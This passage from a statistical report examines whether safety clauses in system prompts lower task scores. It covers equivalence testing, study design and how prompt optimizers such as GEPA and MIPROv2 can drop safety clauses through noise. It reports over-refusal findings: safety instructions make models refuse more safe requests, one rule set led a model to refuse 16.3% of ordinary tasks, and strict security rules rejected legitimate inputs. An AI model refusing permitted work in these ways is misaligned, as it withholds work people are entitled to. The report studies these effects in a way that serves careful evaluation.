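*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same problem with simulated ratings of language learners' writing. With four prompt wordings, the estimated variance in severity between prompts was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. The variance estimate will be too large if the paraphrases change the task and too small if they are nearly identical. If the pilot estimate is still imprecise, the developer should plan for an interaction near the upper end of what seems plausible.

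The four costs also aren't enough to calculate the study's standard error. All four carriers used the same questions, so an unlucky set of questions would shift every cost in the same direction without increasing the spread between them. The developer has to add Q/N to the variance, or fit a mixed model that includes questions as well as carriers.

### Getting by with fewer runs

Two published methods reduce the cost of testing many wordings. Both estimate scores rather than clause costs, so the developer has to adapt them.

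Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a way to choose the number of wordings:

1. Set a margin of error and a confidence level. They suggest one percentage point and 90%.
2. Define which changes to the prompt preserve its meaning.
3. Run a cheap reference model on 100 random versions of the prompt, and find the smallest number of versions whose average reliably falls within the margin of the average for all 100.
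4. Test the other models on that many versions.

On three benchmarks, the number of wordings needed depended on both the model and the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B needed more wordings than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so the smaller model's count was a safe upper limit for the larger one. That may not hold for other pairs of models.

To plan a study of clause cost, the developer would run each wording of the prompt with and without the clause and apply step 3 to the differences. For a rough check without 100 wordings, (1.96 × the standard deviation of the differences)² wordings will put the estimate within one point of the true average 95% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, that means nine wordings. A small model may react to the clause quite differently from a large one, so it is worth checking a few wordings on the model that customers will use.

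*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the other method, PromptEval, which saves runs by leaving most combinations of prompt and question untested. It chooses which combinations to test so that each prompt is used about equally often, and so is each question. It then fits a statistical model from educational testing to the results. In the model's simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends on the quality of the prompt minus the difficulty of the question. The fitted model predicts the missing answers, and each prompt's score is the average of its real and predicted answers.

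On MMLU, this method estimated the spread of scores over 100 prompt templates with only as many evaluations as running two templates in full. Scores near the middle of the spread took the fewest evaluations to estimate, while the best and worst scores took more. Scores also varied more between templates on smaller tests. Averaged over all 57 subjects, they varied relatively little, but within single subjects, which have about 250 questions each, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart.

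PromptEval could hide what the developer wants to measure if its statistical model has one term for the carrier and another for the clause, because such a model assumes that the clause does the same harm in every carrier. The developer should instead treat the versions of each carrier with and without the clause as separate prompts, so that the estimated harm can differ between carriers. Changing the sampling rule so that both versions get the same questions also helps, because it preserves the benefit of pairing.

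### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose the developer has a budget of 5,000 model calls. Testing one question in one carrier takes two calls, one with the clause and one without, so the budget covers 2,500 paired differences. With one carrier, the developer's variance per question was 0.0996, or about 1,000 squared points. Assume that Q accounts for 340 of this and E for the other 660, of which 320 is run-to-run noise. Assume also that the interaction again has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The table compares six ways to allocate the calls.

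| Plan | Different questions needed | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 250 questions, 10 runs | 250 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 1 wording, 2,500 questions | 2,500 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 wordings, the same 250 questions in each | 250 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 wordings, the same 625 questions in each | 625 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 wordings, 250 new questions in each | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
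| 20 wordings, 125 new questions in each | 2,500 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Repeated runs are the worst use of the budget here. In a comparison on MMLU, Messing likewise found that asking every question three times under one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from the best plan, which added new questions until they ran out and then added prompt wordings. Repeats can also mislead if the provider stores replies. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of repeated requests to judge models at first returned an identical stored reply, which made run-to-run noise look like zero.

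The plan with one wording and 2,500 questions would mislead the developer. Its true standard error is 1.6 points, but the usual formula gives 0.6 because a study with one wording contains no information about the interaction. That estimate is 61% too small, which is within the range Messing found.

The developer can more than halve the minimum detectable effect, without making more calls, by dividing the same 2,500 questions among ten carriers. Each question is still asked with and without the clause in the same carrier, so the comparison stays paired. Judd and colleagues describe similar designs, in which each group of participants gets its own set of items. The analysis is also simpler because no two carriers share questions, so a t-test on the ten costs covers every source of error. The t-test raises the minimum detectable effect to 2.5 points with ten carriers and 2.1 with twenty.

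If questions are scarce, the developer should ask all of them in every carrier. If the developer can choose how many questions to write but still wants to ask each one in every carrier, the best number of wordings is √(W × B/Q), where B is the number of paired differences the budget allows. Here that is √(2.25 × 2,500/340), or about four. Wordings and questions then contribute equal error, so a larger budget should go toward more of both. Four times as many calls would allow twice as many wordings and twice as many questions.

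These call counts are for measuring only the total cost of the clause. Adding a placebo clause to every comparison requires a third call, so the same designs would need 7,500 calls.

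## Deciding whether a cost was found, ruled out or left open

Any study produces an estimate of how much the clause lowers the score, with an interval around it. The developer can conclude that the clause lowers the score, that it doesn't lower the score enough to matter, or that the result is inconclusive. Many published comparisons report only whether a difference was significant, so readers can't tell the second conclusion from the third.

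### Why "not significant" does not mean "no cost"

The developer's test of 250 questions had about a 17% chance of detecting a true cost of two points. Such a test would therefore give a non-significant result 83% of the time if the clause had that cost, and 95% of the time if it had none. Because these figures are so close, a non-significant result raises the odds that the clause has no cost by a factor of only 0.95/0.83, or about 1.1. In a study with 80% power, the same result would raise them by a factor of 0.95/0.20, or almost five.

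Treating "not significant" as "no cost" also rewards weak studies. A developer who wanted to report that a clause has no cost could test it on only 20 questions, where almost no difference would be significant.

After a nonsignificant result, researchers sometimes calculate the study's power from the difference they observed. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against this because the calculation only restates the p-value. The confidence interval is more useful because it shows which costs are still possible.

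### Testing whether a cost is small enough

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the clause has no effect. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter, and the data have to show otherwise:

1. Before seeing any results, choose a margin, the smallest cost that would change the decision. Here it is two points.
2. Test whether the data are incompatible with a cost of two points or more.
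3. Test whether they are also incompatible with a gain of two points or more.
4. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% interval (the estimate ± 1.645 standard errors) lies entirely between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests, one at each end, has a 5% error rate.

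The table shows three possible results with a two-point margin. Costs and intervals are in percentage points.

| Questions | Losses | Gains | Cost | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 130 | 70 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.4 | 1.8 to 4.2 | Cost found |
| 2,000 | 104 | 96 | 0.4 | −1.0 to 1.8 | −0.8 to 1.6 | Two-point cost ruled out |
| 250 | 15 | 10 | 2.0 | −1.9 to 5.9 | −1.3 to 5.3 | Undecided |

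In the first row, the 95% interval lies above zero, so the clause lowers the score, though possibly by slightly less than two points. In the second row, the estimate is 1.6 points, or 2.3 standard errors, below the margin. If the true cost were two points, an estimate this low would occur only about 1% of the time. The third row is the developer's original test, which neither finds a cost nor rules one out.

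Equal scores can also leave the question open. With 12 losses and 12 gains on the 250 questions, the estimated cost would be zero, but the 90% interval would run from −3.2 to 3.2 points. In a very large study, a cost can be real but smaller than the margin. With 440 losses and 360 gains in 8,000 questions, the estimated cost is one point and the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7. The developer should report a small cost rather than no cost.

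A developer who doesn't mind if a clause raises the score can skip step 3. The procedure is then a non-inferiority test, which the clause passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below two points.

Ruling out a cost takes at least as much data as finding one. If the clause has no effect and 10% of questions are discordant, the full equivalence test needs about 2,100 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If the true cost is one point, it needs about 6,200, because that cost is closer to the margin. If the conclusion is meant to cover other wordings, the interval also has to account for variation between them.

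The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always choose one that the results meet. The original 250-question test, for example, would pass with a margin of six points. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* shows how setting the margin in advance prevents this. In one of its experiments, a coding agent wrote 59 Python programs with and without security requirements selected from a manual. With the requirements, the number passing all functional tests fell from 25 to 20, with nine programs getting worse and four improving. The 90% interval for the loss runs from about −1 to 18 points, which extends past the five-point margin, so the study correctly reports that the agent did not meet the margin. A less careful study might have reported "no significant loss", since an exact test gives p = 0.27.

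### Testing many clauses or benchmarks

Suppose the developer tests five clauses on four benchmarks, which makes 20 comparisons. If no clause has any effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance of at least one significant cost is 40%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a p-value has to be below 0.0025, and the chance of even one false positive stays below 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

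The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It allows some false positives but is designed to keep them to 5% of the significant results on average. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20 and so on. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

If five clauses tested on one benchmark have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, four results are significant without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni or Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screen if the developer will retest the flagged clauses on new questions. Bonferroni and Holm are stricter, so they are better when nobody will check the result again.

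If a clause's measured cost is no longer significant after correction, the result changes from "cost found" to "undecided". The developer still needs an equivalence test before ruling out a cost.

Equivalence tests on several benchmarks need no correction for multiple comparisons if the developer has to pass all of them. Suppose it wants to claim that a clause costs less than two points on each of four benchmarks. The claim is false only if the cost is two points or more on at least one benchmark, and the clause has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on that benchmark. But with 80% power on each of four independent benchmarks, a harmless clause passes all four tests only 41% of the time. Naming one main benchmark in advance avoids most of these difficulties.

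### Why weak studies exaggerate

A significant result from a small study also tends to overstate the true difference. Card and colleagues simulated comparisons in which two models truly differed by two points and disagreed in correctness on 10% of questions, which matches the developer's case. With 500 questions, power was about 25%, and significant results overstated the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000, power was nearly 80% and the factor was 1.1.

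The exaggeration happens because only unusually large differences reach significance in a small study. With the developer's 250 questions, if a clause truly lowered the score by two points, the average significant result would show a drop of about five. If the true drop were half a point, significant results would overstate it by a factor of about nine, and about a quarter of them would show a gain instead.

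The same distortion appears when a researcher highlights the largest drop among several models or tests, and it can also appear when a developer keeps adding questions until the result is significant. Card and colleagues point out that adding questions this way always produces a significant result eventually, so the developer should fix the number of questions in advance. Before acting on a large cost from a small study, the developer should measure it again on new questions and expect it to shrink.

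### Checking the method on known answers

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to check a measurement method before trusting its null results. Kaplan tested whether fine-tuning (further training on new examples) had changed the safety behaviour of two small open models. The main test had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether a model would decline resources or access that its task didn't require. Another model labelled the replies.

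In the first check, a null test, each version of a model answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. The 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases on the main test, the 5% expected by chance, and in 1 of 40 and 0 of 40 on two other tests. The measured difference was still typically about three points.

The second was a positive control, a change the test ought to detect. Kaplan trained one version of a model on subtly harmful medical advice and another on correct advice for the same questions. The version trained on harmful advice gave 12 percentage points fewer acceptable answers on the main test (95% interval 8 to 17). An earlier trial with fewer questions had shown a drop of about 18 points. The drop was likely to be somewhat smaller in the main test, because Kaplan had chosen this behaviour for its clear shift in the trial.

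When the method detected no change, Kaplan reported an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice was within three points of the one trained on correct advice. For some other comparisons, the bound was wider than five points, and Kaplan says only that the method detected no change. Kaplan used five points as a reference but did not fix it before the measurements, so these are not formal equivalence tests, though readers can still compare the bounds with a margin of their own.

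The three-point bound leaves out differences between servers, which alone moved the unmodified model's score by up to about three points. It also holds only with reasoning switched on. With reasoning off, the same 75% model scored 30 points lower than the one trained on correct advice, so a clause shown to have no cost in one setting may still have one in another.

Running the identical prompt twice already gives the developer a null test. For a positive control, the developer could withhold the appliance manual from 5% of the questions, chosen at random. With accuracy at 82%, the score should fall by 4.1 points, or less if the model can answer some of those questions without the manual. If the study can't detect that drop, its failure to detect a clause cost is only weak evidence that there is none. The drop the control produces should be close in size to the margin, because detecting a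 12-point drop doesn't show that the study could detect a two-point one.

### Two early measurements

Published studies of safety prompts rarely include an equivalence test, so readers have to judge the results by what the researchers compared, how many questions and wordings they used, and how wide the interval is.

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, published one of the earliest measurements of how a safety prompt affects a model's performance. They tested a small open model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that another language model marks out of ten. They tried their own four-sentence safety prompt, which told the model to "avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content", and the safety prompt from a rival model, Llama 2.

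| System prompt | Average score over 10 runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.84 | 0.07 |
| Mistral's safety prompt | 6.58 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2's safety prompt | 6.38 | 0.07 |

The Mistral prompt lowered the average by 0.26 over ten runs, with a standard error of 0.03 and a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.31. Run-to-run noise can't explain the drop, so the cost is real for these 80 conversations and this exact prompt.

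A claim about conversations beyond those tested is less certain, because the standard deviations don't include variation from the choice of conversations. If the prompt's effect varied between conversations with a standard deviation of one mark, the interval would widen to 0.03–0.49. Jiang and colleagues published only the averages, so readers can't calculate the actual standard deviation between conversations. The two safety prompts also differed from each other by 0.20, almost as much as the better one differed from no prompt. Because the baseline had no system prompt, the drop could come from the safety content, the other instructions ("respond with utmost utility") or the presence of any prompt at all.

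With the Mistral prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests. The report doesn't include how many it declined without the prompt, so the prompt's benefit is unknown. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* documentation now marks the option as deprecated and recommends a separate moderation feature.

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write the server side of web applications, and checked each program with functional tests and real attacks rather than a judge's marks. They also tried two security reminders on some of the best models. A generic one asked for good security practice, and an "oracle" one listed every weakness the attacks would target. The oracle reminder produced the most programs that were both working and secure, but it generally reduced the number that worked at all.

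A real cost is plausible here, because secure code takes more work. Among working programs, those that resisted the attacks were 5.9% longer on average than those that didn't. But the oracle reminder is a poor guide to an ordinary safety clause. Vero and colleagues used only one version of it, and they call it unrealistic because a developer can seldom foresee every weakness.

The effective sample size is also smaller than 392, because the tasks came from 28 scenarios, each written in 14 programming frameworks. Tasks from the same scenario are related, like questions from one appliance manual. If the correlation between them were 0.25, the 392 tasks would give about as much information as 92 unrelated ones.

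### Three recent tests

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) repeated part of BaxBench with newer models. Each run covered the 28 scenarios in one framework, with one program per scenario. The table gives the number of working programs with and without the oracle reminder.

| Run | Without reminder | With reminder | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, FastAPI framework | 26 | 27 | +3.6 |
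| Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent, FastAPI | 23 | 22 | −3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent, Flask framework | 24 | 18 | −21.4 |

Each scenario counts for 3.6 points, so the smallest change a run can show is larger than a two-point margin. Even if only one scenario changed in the seemingly reassuring first run, a 95% interval for the cost would be about −15 to 8 points.

The drop of six programs in the third run isn't enough to establish a cost. Its exact p-value depends on how many scenarios changed in each direction, which the published totals don't show, but it can't be lower than 0.031, the value for six losses and no gains. That is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017 for three runs, so all three runs are undecided. The study states that it can't test equivalence with 28 tasks.

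Besides the reminder, the study tested a longer set of security requirements. In the first run's setting, six programs that worked without these requirements failed with them, and one that failed without them worked. Four of the six failed because they were stricter than the tests allowed, for example by rejecting the password "pass1". Those four failures are a real cost if customers would run into the same restriction.

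Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, examined a narrower kind of harm, the refusal of legitimate work. They gave six models the descriptions of 731 ordinary software tasks, with various defences against malicious requests in place. Under the five existing defences used as baselines, no model refused any task on safety grounds.

Seeing no refusals in 731 tasks puts a likely upper limit on a model's refusal rate, but doesn't prove the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusals is (1 − p)⁷³¹. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/731, or 0.4%, so each model's refusal rate on similar tasks is probably below 0.4%, well within a two-point margin.

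But the result is weak evidence about safety clauses, because four of the five baselines are separate filters or checkers, and the fifth mainly marks which text the model should not trust. The SkillShield defence is closer to a safety clause, since it adds about 2,400 tokens of security rules to the system prompt and tells the model to refuse harmful requests entirely. With rules drawn from known attacks, the average refusal rate was between 0.11% and 0.14%. With rules drawn from an agent's past failures, it was usually low too, but one set led one model to refuse 16.3% of the tasks, compared with 0.27% for the same model with the corresponding set drawn from known attacks. A developer who had tested only one of these two sets could have concluded that such rules cause many refusals or almost none, depending on the set.

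None of these figures show whether the models could still do the work, because each model only replied once to a task description. A clause could make an agent abandon one task in ten halfway through and still produce no refusals in this test.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked whether safety instructions help a model recognise unsafe requests or just make it refuse more often. They tested 13 models with 72 system prompts, including three wordings for every condition. Their method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Then

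discriminability = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Higher discriminability means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower criterion means it refuses more readily. Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones, and a new clause raises these rates to 95% and 10%. Discriminability stays at 2.93, but the criterion falls from 0.18 to −0.18, so the model refuses more requests of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

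The average criterion was 0.30 for prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 for prompts that put answering first. It was lower with refusal first in all 13 models, which would be very unlikely by chance. At a typical discriminability of 2.4, lowering the criterion from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4.0% to 6.7%. More explicit instructions also made models refuse more readily.

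This is the clearest finding of a cost among the recent tests, though the cost is in refusals, not accuracy. Its size won't carry over to the appliance assistant, because many of the safe requests came from a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous, which customers seldom ask. The test also compared two opposite instructions, so it probably overstates the effect of adding a safety clause to a neutral prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each of the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests, too few to measure the shift in any one of them.

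The finding about discriminability is weaker. Prompt type had a small but significant effect on discriminability. More explicit wording had no significant effect (p = 0.14), but Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test for equivalence, so a small improvement or loss is still possible.

### Evidence from other instructions

Two reports from Anthropic concern instructions in general. In April 2026, Anthropic removed a brevity instruction from Claude Code's prompt after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more.

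The company's earlier tests, over several weeks, had missed the drop, possibly because they were too small or because they covered tasks that the limit didn't affect. Adding more questions would fix only the first problem. A test can miss a safety clause's effect in the same way if the clause affects one kind of task, such as questions about gas boilers, and the test contains few of them.

The 3% drop could be partly due to chance, since the company removed lines one at a time and ran several evaluations. If it had removed 20 lines and run ten evaluations each time, chance would have produced about five significant drops among the 200 comparisons. The drop appeared in both models that Anthropic names, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the company singled it out because it was large, so the true drop may be smaller than 3%.

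The case shows that one line in a prompt can plausibly do harm that weeks of testing miss. It isn't evidence that a safety clause would cause a 3% drop, because a word limit restricts almost every reply, while the appliance assistant's clause applies only to repairs that could injure someone. Anthropic also says that the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it might have done less harm in another prompt. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this prompt, and releases riskier changes gradually.

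In the July report, Anthropic described removing over 80% of the same prompt with "no measurable loss", but gave no margin or interval for this null result. Checking for a loss tests whether the instructions were helping. The developer is asking whether a clause has a cost, which would show up as a gain after removal, and the report doesn't mention a gain.

Anthropic kept some of the instructions in other forms. It moved its guidance on code review and verification into separate files that the model can open when it needs them, and moved advice about tools into the tools' descriptions. It replaced detailed rules about code comments with a general instruction to match the surrounding code. The evaluations therefore compared two ways of guiding the model and did not test removing guidance altogether.

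Even a precise result would apply only to the whole set of changes. If removing one line raised the score by two points and removing another lowered it by two, the total would not change. The report supports the idea that newer models need fewer detailed rules for coding, but it can't show that any particular safety clause is costly, harmless or unnecessary.

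## How optimizers mistake noise for a gain from deleting a clause

When the assistant answers 205 questions correctly without the clause and 200 with it, the developer can treat the result as inconclusive and collect more data. But an automatic prompt optimizer usually has to pick one of the two prompts immediately. If it uses task score alone, it will delete the clause because of a five-question difference.

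### The optimizer's loop

Most optimizers repeat a loop like this:

1. A language model writes one or more edited versions of the current prompt, usually after reading some questions that the assistant got wrong.
2. The optimizer scores each version on a selection set, the questions it uses to choose between prompts.
3. If the best version scores higher than the current prompt, it becomes the current prompt.
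4. The loop starts again, until the budget runs out.

An edited prompt may add a rule, reword a sentence or leave out a clause. The optimizer treats these edits alike because it compares only the prompts' scores.

GEPA and MIPROv2 are two such optimizers. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single current one. In each round, it picks a prompt from the pool, favouring those with the top score on the most selection questions. It runs the prompt on a few training questions, and a language model rewrites the instruction using the answers, the scores and any written feedback. If the rewrite scores higher on the same few questions, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best average score on that set.

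MIPROv2 grew out of MIPRO, an optimizer that Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) presented in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. MIPROv2 writes all its candidate instructions at the start, then searches for the best combination of instruction and worked examples. It chooses what to try next by Bayesian optimization, which uses past trials to predict which combinations are promising. Each trial uses 35 questions by default, according to the documentation of DSPy, a software library that includes both optimizers. Every few trials, MIPROv2 scores the leading combination on the full selection set, and at the end it returns the one that scored highest there. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of search can't improve the proposals themselves. If every newly written instruction omits the safety clause, no later step can put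 it back.

Selection sets are often small. DSPy recommends at least 300 examples, though it suggests that 30 can provide substantial value. It also suggests using 80% of the examples for validation, which leaves 24 out of 30 for selection. For GEPA, DSPy recommends the smallest selection set that still matches the real task, because scoring each prompt on fewer questions leaves more of the budget for trying new prompts.

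### Deleting one clause

Suppose a clause has no true effect on the task score, and an optimizer tests deleting it on 16 questions. As in the developer's test, 10% of questions are discordant, so each question has a 5% chance of going from wrong to right when the clause is deleted and a 5% chance of going from right to wrong.

The chance that none of the 16 answers changes is 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%. The prompts can also tie if gains and losses cancel, for example with one of each, which brings the total chance of a tie to 34%. The other 66% splits evenly, so the prompt without the clause scores higher about 33% of the time. If ties go to the shorter prompt, the optimizer accepts the deletion about 67% of the time.

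The rule for ties therefore matters a lot on a small selection set. *SePO* (2026) describes another optimizer, which rejects new prompts that score below their parent and so would accept a tie. GEPA requires an improvement on its first few questions, three by default. A deletion that has no effect would pass that first check about 13% of the time.

The table gives the chance that the deletion succeeds for clauses with different true effects, assuming 10% discordant questions throughout.

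| True effect of the clause on the score | Wins outright, 16 questions | Wins or ties, 16 questions | Wins outright, 256 questions | Wins or ties, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 2 points | 24% | 58% | 13% | 18% |
| None | 33% | 67% | 46% | 54% |
| Lowers it by 2 points | 42% | 76% | 82% | 87% |

With 16 questions, the optimizer can hardly distinguish a clause that helps the task from one that harms it. With 256 it does much better, except on clauses with no effect on the score, shown in the middle row. More questions make ties rarer, so such a clause becomes more likely to lose outright, with a probability approaching one half. A good safety clause may well belong in that row, because it matters on the rare dangerous repair and makes no difference on ordinary questions.

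An optimizer is more likely to drop a safety clause when it tries several edits at once. Suppose it writes four versions of the prompt, each missing a different safety clause, and none of the clauses affects the score. Noise alone then decides which of the five prompts, including the current one, scores highest. If ties are rare, the current prompt wins only about one time in five.

### Many clauses and many rounds

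If a prompt has ten clauses that don't affect the score, and the optimizer tests the deletion of each on 16 fresh questions, it will delete 3.3 of them on average. It will keep all ten only about 2% of the time. If it runs five such tests on one clause, the clause has a 14% chance of remaining in the prompt.

Optimizers usually reuse the same selection set, which slows the loss of clauses. The current prompt was often chosen partly through luck on those questions, and a new version has to beat that lucky score. If all versions are equally good and ties are rare, the tenth attempted deletion succeeds only if it scores best of the 11 prompts tried so far, a chance of roughly one in 11. Ten attempts would then remove about two clauses, compared with nearly five on fresh questions. But the developer may run the optimizer again with new questions, perhaps after a model update. The current prompt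 then loses the advantage of its lucky score, and the remaining clauses are at risk again.

Reusing a selection set also makes a deleted clause hard to recover. If the assistant's answers are repeatable and deleting the clause raised the score by one question, restoring it will lower the score by the same amount.

Once a safety clause has been deleted, the optimizer may never try adding it back. The model that writes the edits responds to wrong answers on the task, and a wrong answer about descaling a kettle is no reason to add a warning about injuries. If the optimizer proposed adding the clause as often as deleting it, chance would restore the clause about as often as it removed it. But if the optimizer proposes only deletions, it will eventually lose every clause that the score doesn't reward, even if each loss is rare.

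A clause is more likely to disappear in a rewrite than in a deliberate deletion. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's final prompts were about twice as long as the starting ones, so GEPA wasn't generally trimming text. But the model writing a new version may fail to copy the clause. If the new version also contains a useful rule that raises the score by ten points, the optimizer will probably select it for that real improvement, and nobody will have measured how the clause affected the score.

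GEPA offers some protection against losing a clause permanently. The starting prompt stays in its pool, and later rounds can build on it as long as it has the top score on some question and no other prompt dominates it. That keeps a copy of the clause available during the search, but GEPA still chooses the final prompt based on average score.

### The winner's curse

Even when several candidates are equally good, one will usually score highest. The optimizer picks that one, and its score probably overstates how good it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It resembles the exaggeration in small studies that report only significant results, but it can arise just from choosing the highest score, without a significance test.

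Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Suppose an optimizer compares K candidates on n fresh questions. Their true effects differ with a standard deviation of s, and each candidate's score also contains some luck of its own, with variance v per question. If both follow bell curves, then on average

overstatement = κ × e²/√(s² + e²), where e² = v/n

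Here κ is the expected value of the highest of K random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16.

The variance v includes only the luck specific to each candidate. If the current prompt happens to do badly on these questions, all the candidates look better by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In practice, v is about half the share of questions on which two candidates disagree. If they disagree on 10%, v is about 0.05.

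When the candidates are all equally good, s is zero, the formula reduces to κ × √(v/n), and the winner's apparent gain is entirely luck. With four candidates and 16 questions, that gain is 1.03 × √(0.05/16), or about 5.8 points. With 256 questions, it is 1.4 points.

If the candidates do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. With a true spread of three points, the top scorer of four will appear to be 6.5 points above the average candidate on 16 questions, but only 1.5 points of that lead are real. On 256 questions, the top scorer will appear to be 3.4 points above the average, and 2.8 of those points are real, so the larger set leads to a better choice even though the apparent lead is smaller.

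The optimizer then keeps the winner only if it beats the current prompt. This second filter makes the overstatement larger when most edits are harmful. Suppose a single edit truly lowers the score by one standard error. It will look like an improvement only 16% of the time, but when it does, its measured effect will be too high by 1.5 standard errors on average, and the optimizer will log it as a gain.

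### Hu and Tang's experiments

Hu and Tang tested how much of this happens in working loops. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions by the kind of answer they need (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by what the customer wants (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model saw the current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions of under 120 words each. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current instruction on the selection set, which was the same in every round. To measure real progress, Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out questions that the loop never used for selection.

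In exploratory runs, every rewrite was scored on the held-out set. On TREC, at least 75% of the first rewrites improved on the starting instruction, which was only one sentence long. After the first round, 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. When 16 questions were used to select the winner, its real lead over the average rewrite in its round was 1 to 51% of its measured lead.

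Hu and Tang then preregistered a larger study with new questions and eight runs per condition, using models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction's score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the 16-question loops showed an average improvement of 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started.

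More selection questions didn't always lead to a better instruction. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 questions raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points, which was not significant.

A one-sentence starting instruction leaves more room for real improvement than a prompt that a developer has already refined. So Hu and Tang repeated the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that one of the model's earlier runs had produced. Only 5% of rewrites now improved accuracy on TREC. On Banking77, 45% did, but only 5% improved it by more than two points.

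They also ran GEPA and MIPROv2 with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model writing the instructions. The table compares the gain, in points, on the selection set with the gain on the 600 held-out questions. For GEPA runs that started from one sentence, it shows the results after 2,250 scored answers.

| Method and start | Task | Apparent gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Apparent gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
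|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, refined instruction | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Simple loop, refined instruction | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, refined instruction | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, refined instruction | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
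| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The rows for refined instructions come closest to the appliance assistant's situation. With 16 selection questions, GEPA's own scores showed a 25-point gain on each task, but at most about four of those points were real. A developer reading those scores would have had little reason to question the new prompt, whatever it had left out.

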